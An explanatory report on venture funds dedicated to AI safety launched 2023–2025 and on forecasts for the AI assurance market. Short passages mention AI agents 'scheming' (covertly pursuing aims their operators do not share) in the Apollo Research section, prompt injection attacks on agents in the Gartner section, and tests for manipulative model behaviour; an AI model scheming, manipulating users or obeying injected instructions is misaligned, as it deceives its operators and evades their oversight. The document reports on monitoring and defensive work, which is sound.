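# Dedicated AI safety venture funds launched between 2023 and 2025

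## What an AI safety venture fund is and which funds count

A dedicated AI safety fund is a venture fund whose stated purpose is to invest only or mainly in companies that reduce risks from artificial intelligence. Such a company might sell tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models, or software that protects models from attack. Investors set up a few of these funds between 2023 and 2025. The best known are Juniper Ventures, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF) and Halcyon Ventures, all in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their managers are betting that a company can both make AI safer and make money. Venture capital is still an unusual way to fund safety work. *Funding*, an online directory of the field's funders, has about 65 entries, and only ten are labelled "venture capitalist". Most of the others give grants.

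### How a venture fund works

The managers of a venture fund raise a pool of money, buy stakes in young companies with it, and try to sell those stakes later for more than they paid. In the United States the pool is usually a limited partnership, which, as Carta's *Venture capital fund structures* explains, has at least one general partner and at least one limited partner. The general partners choose the companies and run the fund. The limited partners, typically university endowments, pension funds and wealthy people, provide the money. They usually promise an amount and the general partners call for it in instalments, most of it during an investment period of three to five years, according to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025).

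General partners take about 2% of the fund each year as a management fee and keep 20% of any profit, an arrangement the industry calls "2 and 20". NYU Entrepreneurial Institute's *Understanding VC Fund Structure & Economics* (2025) gives the example of a $100 million fund, whose fee comes to $2 million a year for salaries and running costs. On the same terms, a $10 million fund would have $200,000 a year, which pays for very few people. General partners can become rich from the profit share, but under the standard terms it depends only on the price at which they sell their stakes, so a fund that made AI much safer but lost money would pay them no profit share.

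Most funds last about ten years. The general partners make new investments in the first two to four, then put more money into the companies that are doing well. The fund gets cash back at an "exit", when another company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. If some companies need longer, the limited partners can agree to extend the fund by a year or two, as Coding VC's *Behind the Scenes at a VC Fund, Part 3* describes. A fund that opened in 2024 would normally finish around 2034. As of late 2026, no fund from the 2023–2025 group is close to having final returns.

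Startups raise money from outside investors in rounds. The first two are pre-seed and seed, when a company may have no revenue. The next round, Series A, is generally larger and comes when the company has something customers want. Dedicated AI safety funds invest mainly in the early rounds, when a modest sum buys a meaningful share of a company but most companies fail.

Venture funds depend on a few large gains because most of their investments lose money. According to the NYU Entrepreneurial Institute, 75% of startups do not return their investors' capital, and only one or two companies in a portfolio of ten produce very large gains. *Category Creation in Biology*, by Luciani, Rodriguez and Kan, reports that about 6% of venture deals over thirty years produced about 60% of the returns. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of ten companies. If seven lose everything and two only give the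 money back, the last company has to return $28 million for the fund to triple its $10 million.

Because nobody knows beforehand which company that will be, general partners want each one to have a chance of becoming very large. This limits what a safety fund can sensibly invest in. A small consultancy that tests AI models well and earns enough to pay its staff may do a great deal for safety, but its returns cannot make up for seven failed investments.

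### SAFEs and valuation caps

Early investors often sign a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", instead of buying shares outright. The startup accelerator Y Combinator introduced this contract in late 2013 and revised it in 2018. The investor pays now and gets shares later, when the company first sells stock at a set price. Y Combinator's *Download the Safe* emphasizes that a SAFE has no maturity date and that the two sides usually negotiate only one number, the valuation cap.

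The cap is the highest company valuation at which the investor's money converts into shares. Y Combinator's *Quick Start Guide* works through the arithmetic for $500,000 of SAFEs with a cap of $5 million:

- If the company does well and new investors value it at, say, $20 million, the SAFE still converts as if the company were worth $5 million. Its holders get $500,000 ÷ $5 million, or 10%, before the new money comes in. If the new investors then take 20% of the company, that 10% shrinks to 8%.
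- If the company does badly and new investors value it at $4 million, the cap no longer matters. The SAFE converts at the new investors' lower price, and its holders get about 12.5% before the new money comes in.

A valuation cap limits what an early investor pays if the company succeeds. It is not the company's valuation on the day of signing, and it is unrelated to the size of the investing fund. One online digest of TechCrunch's *Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI 'safety' fund* (2025) mixes these up, listing "a $10 million fund cap" for SAIF when $10 million is the valuation cap in the fund's standard SAFE.

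A SAFE can also end without a new round. If another company buys the startup, the SAFE holder receives either the original investment or the value of the shares it would have received at the cap, whichever is greater. If the startup closes, the holder has a claim to its money back, but creditors are paid first and little may be left. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* for crowdfunding investors warns that a SAFE is not a current stake in the company and may never become one, for example if the company earns enough never to need more capital and nobody buys it. An AI testing firm that can support itself on customers' fees could be in this position.

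### Three tests for a dedicated fund

To count as a dedicated AI safety venture fund in this report, a fund must meet three criteria. Its managers must have stated that its purpose is to invest only or mainly in companies that reduce risks from AI. It must take equity, directly or through SAFEs, rather than give grants. Its managers must also have opened or publicly launched their first fund between 2023 and 2025.

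The purpose test relies on public statements because the agreements between general and limited partners are private. This makes the test fairly loose. Geoff Ralston, the former Y Combinator president who founded SAIF, described a broad field for the fund in *Accelerating Safely*. He asked for tools to improve alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend), as well as forecasting software, early warning of new pathogens and better tools for negotiating treaties.

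DNV, a Norwegian assurance company that has invested in Juniper's second fund, describes the firm as "dedicated exclusively" to AI assurance, which means testing, measuring and documenting whether an AI system is safe, secure and performs as claimed. But MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, a page on which the firm's partners offer to mentor researchers, defines assurance broadly enough to include energy, computer hardware and insurance. Mike McCormick, the founder of Halcyon Ventures, uses even broader language, "security and resilience for the AGI era". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the full range of human mental work.

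All three funds count because each ties its investments to the risks of AI, though their portfolios are not made up only of laboratories that study how to keep a model honest.

### Cases near the boundary

The AI Safety Fund has the most confusing name of these funds. It fails the equity test because it makes research grants, which give the funder no share in the recipient. Its date and purpose do fit. It is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund began in October 2023 and has more than $10 million from those companies and from philanthropists.

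Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, illustrates the difference between a grant and a venture investment because it has received both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025 lists Apollo among 11 recipients of grants totalling more than $5 million. Apollo's grant pays for monitors that detect "scheming" by AI agents, the covert pursuit of aims their operators do not share. Juniper's second fund has also invested in Apollo. The Forum's grant will have served its purpose if the monitors work, but Juniper also needs Apollo to become valuable.

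The Anthology Fund takes equity and started in July 2024 (*Menlo Ventures and Anthropic team up on a $100M AI fund*, 2024), but it fails the purpose test because it is a general AI fund that invests in some safety companies. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, supplies the fund's $100 million. At the launch, Anthropic named "trust and safety tooling" as one of five areas, alongside consumer products and AI infrastructure. Menlo Ventures promises in *Powering AI Innovation* to back exceptional ideas "across all sectors". By August 2025 the fund had backed more than 30 companies, according to Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025). They include a voice dictation app, a maker of AI for tax teams, and Goodfire, which builds tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model.

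Accelerators are harder to classify. An accelerator gives a group of new or future founders advice, introductions and often some money over a few months. Three accelerators are borderline cases.

Fifty Years, a venture firm that invests across science and engineering, runs a free 13-week course called 5050 with a track for AI researchers who want to start companies "for a safe and aligned future". The firm may later invest in a graduate, but the course itself is education and fails the equity test because Fifty Years takes no equity in return.

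Entrepreneur First, a London company that helps people find co-founders, does invest. F4 Fund's *Entrepreneur First* lists its usual terms as a first phase without equity, then up to $250,000 by SAFE. In May 2024 its co-founder Matt Clifford announced a small group of startups working on "def/acc", or defensive acceleration, the idea that the best answer to dangerous technology is often better protective technology. Clifford (2024), in *Introducing def/acc at EF*, called it "a particularly good way to think about AI". However, Microsoft, which supplied the group with cloud computing, listed pandemics, cybercrime and nuclear threats alongside AI safety. The programme is therefore too broad to pass the purpose test, and it was also only one part of a general investor's business.

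Seldon Lab in San Francisco is the closest call. It works only with startups in AI security and assurance and invests in them, offering up to $500,000 according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*. Its co-founder Esben Kran is a partner at Juniper, Juniper's Nick Fitz advises it, and Ralston was the keynote guest at its April 2026 demo day. It is not on the list because it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter alongside shareholders' interests. It raises money by selling SAFEs in itself, so its backers are investing in an accelerator business rather than a fund with limited partners and an end date. Someone who cared less about legal form could reasonably count it.

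General cybersecurity funds are certainly funds, but their purpose is older and wider than AI. Pulse 2.0's *Holly Ventures* reports on one with $33 million, and SYN Ventures has raised $300 million for the same sort of investment. Either could invest in a company that protects AI models from attack, and so could SAIF, because information security is on Ralston's list. The test therefore has to be the limit on what a fund can invest in, not any single investment, and a general cybersecurity fund could fulfil its purpose by investing only in companies that protect email.

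Lionheart Ventures, Mythos Ventures, Polaris Ventures and Metaplanet have strong ties to AI safety, but this report also excludes them because their stated aims go beyond the risks of AI.

### Shared names

Searches for these funds also turn up other organisations with the same names. The networking company Juniper Networks has an investment arm also called Juniper Ventures. Juniper Networks' *Juniper Ventures* page lists holdings in data centres and connected devices. StartupIntros' *Juniper Ventures* profile confuses the AI safety fund with the corporate arm. It opens with founders "making AI secure and beneficial for humanity" and a few lines later describes the investment arm of Juniper Networks.

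A third firm called Juniper Ventures invests in synthetic biology for the climate. TechCrunch's *Juniper Ventures spins out of Climate Capital to invest in synthetic biology* (2024) put its first fund at $10.6 million. That figure could easily be mistaken for the size of the AI safety firm's first fund, which also launched in 2024.

Ralston's Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund also shares the name SAIF with other organisations. The Safe AI Forum is a nonprofit that brings scientists together to discuss extreme AI risks. It announced its independence from its parent organisation in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), two weeks after Ralston launched his fund. SAIF Partners is an Asian private equity firm that PitchBook's *SAIF Partners Overview* dates to 2001. Private Equity International's *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* correctly lists Ralston as the founder, but the news stories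 under his name include one about a Chinese dating app's $70 million funding round, in which SAIF Partners took part.

Halcyon Ventures has a sister nonprofit, Halcyon Futures, which makes grants and helps start new organisations. Neither is connected to the Halcyon that sells ransomware protection or to the Fenwick client Halcyon, which makes AI for the energy industry.

### The funds

Juniper's and SAIF's launch dates are clear, but Halcyon's depends on whether one counts the nonprofit or the investment firm. McCormick writes on Founder Lodge that he founded Halcyon in 2023 and describes it as both. An online profile, *Mike Mccormick*, dates the nonprofit to 2022 and the investment firm to 2025. For the fund, 2025 is the better date. Halcyon's usual investment stage is also less certain than Juniper's. F4 Fund's *Juniper Ventures* lists Juniper's as pre-seed and seed, while Tech.eu's *Investor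 profile* (2026) records Halcyon Ventures in one European pre-seed round, in January 2026.

Dedicated AI safety funds launched between 2023 and 2025, as of December 2026:

| Fund | Launch year | Founders | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper Ventures | 2024 | Nick Fitz and Griff Bohm | Pre-seed and seed |
| Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF) | 2025 | Geoff Ralston | Early, before a seed round |
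| Halcyon Ventures | 2025 | Mike McCormick | Early, including pre-seed |

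## AI assurance as a market and the forecast of $276 billion

A fund that invests only in AI assurance needs at least one of its companies to become very large, which can happen only if customers spend a lot on assurance. Juniper Ventures' 2024 AI Assurance Technology Market Report, "Risk and Reward", forecast that the world market would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) presented the forecast to a British policy audience that July in *Assuring growth*. Both were researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The Social Market Foundation and the UK Day One Project published the paper, which is the source for the details below about Juniper's definition, categories and forecast.

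### What the market includes

Juniper calls the field AI assurance technology, or AIAT. It means the "software, hardware, and services that enable organisations to better manage risks from AI". Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways divide it into five areas, with examples of each:

| Area | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Getting AI systems to pursue their developers' goals | AI systems that help researchers develop new alignment techniques |
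| Security | Protecting models, and the computers they run on, from theft and attack | An "AI firewall" that checks what goes into a model and what comes out |
| Auditing | Evaluating an AI system's risks and its compliance with the law | Interpretability tools |
| Risk management | Overseeing how organisations train and use AI | Software for responding to AI incidents |
| Digital authentication | Identifying AI-generated content and AI agents | Watermarks embedded in media files |

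These products have very different customers. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models and might pay for alignment techniques, whereas any business with a customer service chatbot might buy an AI firewall.

The category is also wider than the word "assurance" suggests, and some of what it covers has little to do with whether an AI model is safe. The paper's longer list of examples includes AI systems that defend businesses against ordinary cyberattacks, moderation services for AI-generated content, image search software that finds copyright violations, and tools that monitor the temperature of computer hardware.

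Much of the market did not exist in 2024. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways contrast AIAT with the British government's catalogue of assurance techniques, which lists methods already in use, whereas AIAT also includes technologies at an early stage or not yet built. They cite the market's immaturity as a reason to expect enormous growth, but it also makes the forecast hard to check because there are no past sales to project from.

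### What the forecast implies

$276 billion is about 172 times $1.6 billion. To grow that much in seven years, the market would have to expand by about 109% a year, or slightly more than double every year. At a constant rate it would pass through these values:

| Year | Market size |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.6 billion |
| 2024 | $3.3 billion |
| 2025 | $7.0 billion |
| 2026 | $14.5 billion |
| 2027 | $30 billion |
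| 2028 | $63 billion |
| 2029 | $132 billion |
| 2030 | $276 billion |

More than half of the final total would be added in the last year. Only the first and last values are Juniper's. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways credit the firm's "modelling" but do not describe the method or give figures for the years between. If Juniper expected a slow start, its figure for 2026 would be below $14.5 billion, and later growth would have to exceed 109% a year.

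Juniper's forecast of $276 billion for AI assurance alone is higher than two forecasts for the entire AI software market in 2030. In February 2024 ABI Research (2024), a market research firm, forecast that this market would grow from $35.2 billion in 2023 to nearly $238 billion in 2030. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* puts spending on off-the-shelf governance software at $15.8 billion in 2030, or 7% of all spending on AI software, which implies a total of about $226 billion.

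The comparison is a little unfair to Juniper, because AIAT includes hardware and services as well as software, and forecasts of AI software made early in the boom may turn out to be too low. Dell'Oro Group, which researches the networking and security industries, expects businesses to spend nearly $400 billion on AI systems in 2030, according to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*. Even with that larger figure, Juniper's forecast would mean 69 cents of assurance spending for every dollar businesses spend on AI systems, compared with seven cents for governance software out of every AI software dollar in Forrester's forecast.

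### Other estimates

Nobody else seems to have measured exactly what Juniper did. Most later estimates cover either the security of AI systems or the software companies use to govern them.

The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in August that spending on "securing AI" would reach $2.8 billion in 2026, 83% more than the year before. It expects spending to rise 68.7% to $4.8 billion in 2027 and to reach almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The total includes tools that protect AI applications from attack, tools that control how employees use AI, governance platforms, and gateways that manage the traffic between a company's software and the models it uses. Nearly half of the 2026 figure, about $1.4 billion, is in a category that Gartner labels "other".

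A governance platform is software that keeps a list of a company's AI systems, checks them against laws and internal policies, and collects evidence for regulators. Gartner's August table gives $275 million for these platforms in 2026. In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) had given $492 million for the same year. The February forecast had the platforms passing $1 billion by 2030, which requires growth of only about 19% a year, while the August forecast has growth of 68% in 2027 alone. Gartner did not explain the difference in either release. It may have defined the category more narrowly in August, but the numbers are rough either way.

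Dell'Oro forecasts that the market for "AI systems security" will grow from virtually zero to nearly $8 billion by 2030. It defines this as the protection of AI applications, models and agents, including their prompts, memory and use of tools, and counts nearly 60 companies selling products for it. MarketsandMarkets forecasts that the market for AI trust, risk and security management will grow by about 30% a year, from $3.09 billion in 2026 to $11.61 billion by 2031, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Market for securing AI set to balloon to $11.61 billion by 2031*.

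The British government has the most detailed count of AI assurance companies. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK in November 2024. Together they produced £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of their output minus the goods and services they bought from others. Gross value added is smaller than revenue, so this figure is not directly comparable with the market research firms' numbers.

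Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance, and they accounted for £0.36 billion. The others were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that did assurance in-house. The count depends heavily on which firms are included. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the figure of 524 in its foreword but says in its introduction that the same research identified 161 "UK-based assurance firms".

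Frontier Economics projected that the UK's AI assurance market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035, which implies growth of about 18% a year. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* explains that this projection assumes the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the obstacles to growth remain. In September 2025 the government raised the possible total for 2035 to £18.8 billion if the country removes barriers to the wider use of AI. Reaching that total would require growth of about 30% a year.

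| Source | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Juniper, 2024 | All AIAT, worldwide | $1.6 billion in 2023, $276 billion in 2030 |
| Gartner, August 2026 | Securing AI | $2.8 billion in 2026, $4.8 billion in 2027 |
| Gartner, February 2026 | AI governance platforms | $492 million in 2026, over $1 billion by 2030 |
| Dell'Oro, in ISE Magazine | AI systems security | Nearly $8 billion by 2030 |
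| MarketsandMarkets, in SecurityWorldMarket | AI trust, risk and security management | $3.1 billion in 2026, $11.6 billion in 2031 |
| Forrester | Off-the-shelf AI governance software | $15.8 billion in 2030 |
| DSIT, November 2024 | Assurance by UK firms, gross value added | £1.01 billion in 2024, £6.53 billion possible by 2035 |

### Definitions and growth rates

Juniper's forecast for 2030 is 17 times Forrester's and about 35 times Dell'Oro's, partly because Juniper counts more kinds of product and partly because it expects sales to grow faster.

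One way to isolate the growth assumption is to keep Juniper's definition and its starting point of $1.6 billion, and replace only the growth rate:

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Market in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 18.5% | Implied by the £6.53 billion projection for the UK | $5 billion |
| 30% | Forrester, AI governance software | $10 billion |
| 69% | Gartner, securing AI in 2027 | $62 billion |
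| 83% | Gartner, securing AI in 2026 | $110 billion |
| 109% | Juniper | $276 billion |

Gartner's growth rates cover one or two years. Sustaining them for seven would be unusual, and Gartner expects growth to slow to about 61% in 2028. Even if the market grew by 83% every year from 2023, it would reach only 40% of Juniper's figure.

Juniper's broad definition explains little of the gap between its forecast and Forrester's, because Juniper's starting point was small. Forrester's forecast implies that companies spent about $3.3 billion on governance software in 2024, and Juniper's constant-rate path gives the same amount for all AIAT that year. At Juniper's growth rate, Forrester's $3.3 billion would reach about $270 billion in 2030, so nearly the whole gap comes from the difference in growth rates.

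The British figures support the same conclusion. DSIT's £1.01 billion was about $1.3 billion in 2024, which would be well over a third of the world market on Juniper's forecast path. The UK is unlikely to have had that large a share, so DSIT was probably counting activity that Juniper left out, such as the assurance work of AI developers.

Definitions matter more in the comparison with the security forecasts. At a constant growth rate, Juniper's market would be worth $14.5 billion in 2026, about five times Gartner's $2.8 billion, but Gartner's forecast covers only part of AIAT. Forrester's governance software market would be worth about $5.5 billion that year, and adding it brings the total to roughly $8 billion, with some double counting. Alignment, digital authentication, hardware and consulting might account for a good part of the remaining $6 billion.

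Dell'Oro's and Forrester's forecasts for 2030 add up to about $24 billion, so the remaining areas would have to account for some $250 billion to reach Juniper's $276 billion. There is no sign of demand on that scale. If Gartner's $2.8 billion were the whole market today, sales would have to roughly triple every year for four years to reach Juniper's forecast. AI assurance is growing faster than most industries, but $276 billion by 2030 looks far too high.

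A smaller market could still support a few venture funds. If the market is $20 billion or $30 billion in 2030, several companies could be worth billions of dollars, and a small fund needs to have invested in only one of them. The forecast matters more for how many companies can succeed and how long investors may have to wait.

### Regulation as a source of demand

In 2024, supporters of AI assurance expected companies to buy it mainly because a law required it, a large buyer or an insurer asked for evidence, or the companies themselves feared what might go wrong.

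Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways emphasized regulation most. They compared AI rules with national emissions standards, which had brought large investments into British climate technology, and cited the EU AI Act as an existing source of demand. Article 55 of the Act requires companies that make the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate those models, protect them from attack, reduce their risks and document safety incidents. These companies would need to buy or build tools for each task.

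The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI would affect many more organisations. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, along with safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery. Employers, schools, banks and manufacturers could become customers for testing and documentation.

Most of them do not have to comply yet. The EU had planned to apply the main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 it adopted an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

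- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so both the company and its auditor can use them to decide what to check. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Until they are ready, an assurance startup has to guess what its customers will need to prove.

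The rules remain despite the delay. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. If so, companies will still need assurance, but a fund that invested in 2024 expecting customers in 2026 must keep its startups running for at least another year.

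The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The rules have created some demand for assurance, but from few customers. The Commission has not yet requested standards for these models. It directs developers to a code of practice, which does not give them the presumption of compliance that standards would.

Elsewhere the legal pressure is weaker than it looked in 2024. As an example of mandatory standards, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways cited President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required some AI developers to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Fortune reported in January 2026 that nobody was forcing AI companies to evaluate their models, or to report the results according to any particular standard.

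Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2024 that the government intended to introduce binding requirements for the companies developing the most powerful AI. The government's 2025 roadmap for building up the assurance industry relies on gentler measures, including a voluntary code of ethics for assurance professionals, a description of the skills they need, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

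Gartner still names regulation as the main reason to buy governance platforms. It predicts that AI rules will extend to 75% of the world's economies by 2030 and drive $1 billion in total compliance spending. That would be good business for a few software companies, but it is less than 0.5% of the forecast $276 billion.

### Procurement, insurance and fear of incidents

A large buyer can create demand for AI assurance without a new law. If a health service or defence ministry buys only AI systems that an independent firm has tested, its suppliers have to pay for testing. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted the British government to build assurance standards into its purchasing, though their reason was that failures in government services could badly disrupt national infrastructure and security. Defence would be a natural place to start, since a failure there can kill people. But *Growing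 the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, January 2026) found that various factors still limited both supply and demand for assurance services.

Insurance could work in a similar way. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe how insurers that cover cyberattacks charge less to companies with good security and refuse to cover those with poor security, which gives customers a financial reason to protect themselves. An insurer could likewise offer a discount to a company whose AI models have passed an audit.

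AI is difficult to insure because insurers cannot easily see how a model reaches its decisions, and the law on who pays for the damage is unsettled. Many companies also build on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from all of them at once, which insurers do not expect with house fires.

Armilla, which sells AI liability insurance and would benefit from more demand for it, discusses another organisation's report in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*. The company agrees that commercial incentives, regulation and legal liability should all push customers towards outside evaluation, but that none yet does so strongly enough. One reason is that many organisations do not clearly understand the risks from the AI they use.

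Fear of incidents is driving more sales than any other factor in late 2026, particularly in security. Gartner attributes the growth in spending to new vulnerabilities and to attacks through the third-party and open-source software in AI projects. It expects that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access controls or use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads. An agent that has permission to retrieve data and take actions can do more damage than a chatbot if an attacker fools it.

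This helps some assurance companies more than others. A business that worries about hackers will buy a firewall for its AI, but it has less reason to pay for research into whether a model has hidden goals. Gartner expects the large software vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways. It also expects bigger cybersecurity companies to buy many of the startups now entering the markets for application security and usage control.

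DSIT's 2024 research suggests that most customers sought assurance mainly to protect their reputations. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments, but only 35% were familiar with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. That could mean that many companies wanted help, or that most did not yet feel much pressure to demonstrate compliance.

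Frontier Economics identifies two more basic problems, positive externalities and information asymmetries. A company that pays for thorough testing bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to the public, so companies tend to buy less testing than society needs. Customers also have trouble telling good assurance from bad. The UK government's roadmap says the quality of what is on sale is "currently unclear" and cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm. The market can grow quickly even if the tests sold are poor, so its size alone is weak evidence of safety.

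### The forecaster's interest and the spread of the figure

Juniper had a financial interest in predicting a large market, since it invests only in AI assurance and launched its first fund the year it published the forecast. Such a forecast helps the firm attract limited partners and persuade founders to start companies.

This does not prove that the forecast was dishonest, and others have an interest too. DSIT wants to promote a British industry, and market research firms sell their reports to the companies whose markets they measure. But Juniper's number is far above the others, so it needs more support, and the people who repeated it did not supply any.

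*Assuring Growth*, by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, attributes the $276 billion forecast to "new modelling" in its key points and names Juniper only later, in the answers to frequently asked questions. The summary on the IAPS website also refers to "new modeling" and does not mention Juniper. A reader could easily take the forecast for independent research.

In academic work, Tomei and colleagues (2025) wrote that the need for "AI de-risking" would be worth $276 billion by 2030, citing Juniper's report. *BABL AI Featured in the 2024 AI Assurance Technology Market Report* (Werner, 2024), an article on an AI auditing company's website, mistakenly names the International Panel on the Information Environment as the report's publisher.

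Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways also used the forecast to argue for public spending. They assumed Britain might win about 8.5% of the world market, its share of global cybersecurity sales in 2022, and calculated that British companies could earn almost $24 billion (£18 billion) a year by 2030. They asked the government for £10 million in seed grants and £50 million for prizes and other payments to companies that solve particular assurance problems. Four months later DSIT projected gross value added of £6.53 billion by 2035. Gross value added is always lower than revenue, but this was little more than a third of the think tank's figure for 2030.

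## Juniper Ventures and investment across the assurance industry

Nick Fitz and Griff Bohm founded Juniper Ventures and opened its first fund in 2024. Both had built companies before, but their biographies on the MATS website list no career in AI research.

### The partners

Fitz studied philosophy and policy, then psychology, sociology and public health. In NFX's *Investing Profile*, he lists a post as a behavioural scientist at Duke University. He co-founded and ran Momentum, which sold nonprofit fundraisers software that used AI and behavioural science to suggest which donor to contact, when, and with what message. Virtuous (2025), which makes technology for nonprofits, announced in August 2025 that it had bought Momentum. The announcement gives Fitz's title as co-founder and chief executive, so he seems to have been running the company during Juniper's first year. Juniper's second fund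 received its first money ten weeks after the sale.

Bohm writes on the MATS website that he has "founded three successful businesses and sold two", but does not name them, and that he has now turned to investing in AI safety.

Esben Kran, who founded the research organisation Apart Research and the accelerator Seldon Lab, is now Juniper's platform partner, a title that in venture capital usually means someone who helps companies after the fund has invested. According to Superscout, an investor directory, Juniper helps its startups with fundraising, hiring and product development. Kran also has the safety background that the founders' biographies lack. He co-founded the European Network for AI Safety and built DarkBench, a set of tests for manipulative behaviour in language models. An older biography from Apart Research lists seven funders that had given him grants for AI safety work, including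 Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund.

Kran's two roles complement each other, but they may also conflict. He gets to know Seldon's startups before most investors do, which helps Juniper. Seldon also owns stakes in those startups, and these gain value whenever a later investor pays a higher price. If Juniper is that investor, Kran has an interest on both sides of the deal.

DNV places the firm in San Francisco, while Preqin, a database of private investment firms, lists it in Denver. The second fund's regulatory filing gives a business address in Denver and a mailing address in Berkeley. The partners mentor in the Bay Area, so Denver may be mainly an administrative address.

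### Six layers of "assurance infra"

On its MATS page, Juniper names eighteen areas it wants to fund, grouped into six layers. It calls the field "assurance infra", short for infrastructure. The table keeps Juniper's layers and adds a distinction, which Juniper does not make, between areas that plainly concern safety or security and those that would suit any AI investor.

| Layer | Plainly about safety or security | Would suit any AI fund |
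|---|---|---|
| Hard | None | Energy, hardware, physical networking |
| Cloud | Security, audits | Compute |
| Model | Evaluations, interpretability | Data |
| Runtime | Guardrails, observability | Inference |
| Distribution | Authentication | Agents, integrations |
| Governance | Compliance, insurance, policy | None |

Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. Guardrails are filters that block unwanted requests or outputs, and observability tools record what a model does while people use it. Integrations connect a model to other software.

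By this count, ten areas are about safety and eight are not, though some could be classified differently. Observability could be moved out of the safety group because businesses also buy these tools to cut costs and find ordinary bugs. So could insurance, which makes AI safer only if careful companies pay less for it. Hardware could be moved into the safety group. Juniper has invested in Lucid Computing, which works on location verification, and a government that restricts exports of AI chips needs some way to know where the chips are.

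Energy and compute are the hardest to defend as assurance. A startup that supplies cheap electricity to data centres helps AI companies train larger models, whether or not those models are safe, and could increase the risk by speeding up development. Some energy products might improve safety, such as equipment that lets an operator cut power to a data centre quickly, but Juniper's MATS page gives no reason for including energy on the list.

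Juniper Ventures is unrelated to the venture arm of Juniper Networks. That arm's stated focus areas include new kinds of computer chip, larger networks and cybersecurity. It has no AI safety mission, but a startup making network equipment for data centres could apply to either investor.

The list also differs from the five areas in the firm's market report. It adds energy and compute and has no entry for alignment, although interpretability and evaluations cover some of the same work.

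A venture firm has good reason to define its field broadly, because companies spend far more on power and computing than on testing. If the assurance market stays small, a broad definition lets the firm invest in those larger markets instead. But limited partners who want their money to go only to safety have to trust the firm's judgement, unless the fund's private agreement sets tighter limits.

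So far the partners seem to have made little use of this freedom. Superscout lists twelve companies in the portfolio:

- Alien, Andon Labs, Apollo Research and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC)
- FutureSearch, Goodfire, Gray Swan and Haize Labs
- Lucid Computing, Musubi Labs, Softmax and Workshop Labs

Most of these companies work on models, security or how people use AI, and none is an energy company or makes network equipment. The portfolio is therefore closer to the usual meaning of AI safety than the thesis is.

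### What the filings show

The best evidence of Juniper's size comes from Form D, a notice that a fund files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after it starts raising money privately. Managers report how much they hope to raise and how much investors have agreed to put in so far, but they do not have to name the investors.

Juniper Ventures Fund II (2025) filed its form on 19 November 2025. The fund was seeking $25 million, with a minimum investment of $100,000. It had raised $5.3 million from ten investors, an average of $530,000 each. The first investor had joined on 24 October.

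Juniper aimed to raise $25 million for Fund II and had raised $5.3 million, about a fifth of that, by the date of the filing. DNV announced its $2.5 million commitment in 2026. If that money was not already included in the $5.3 million, Fund II had at least $7.8 million, or 31% of its target. DNV said at the time that the fund was still open to other investors.

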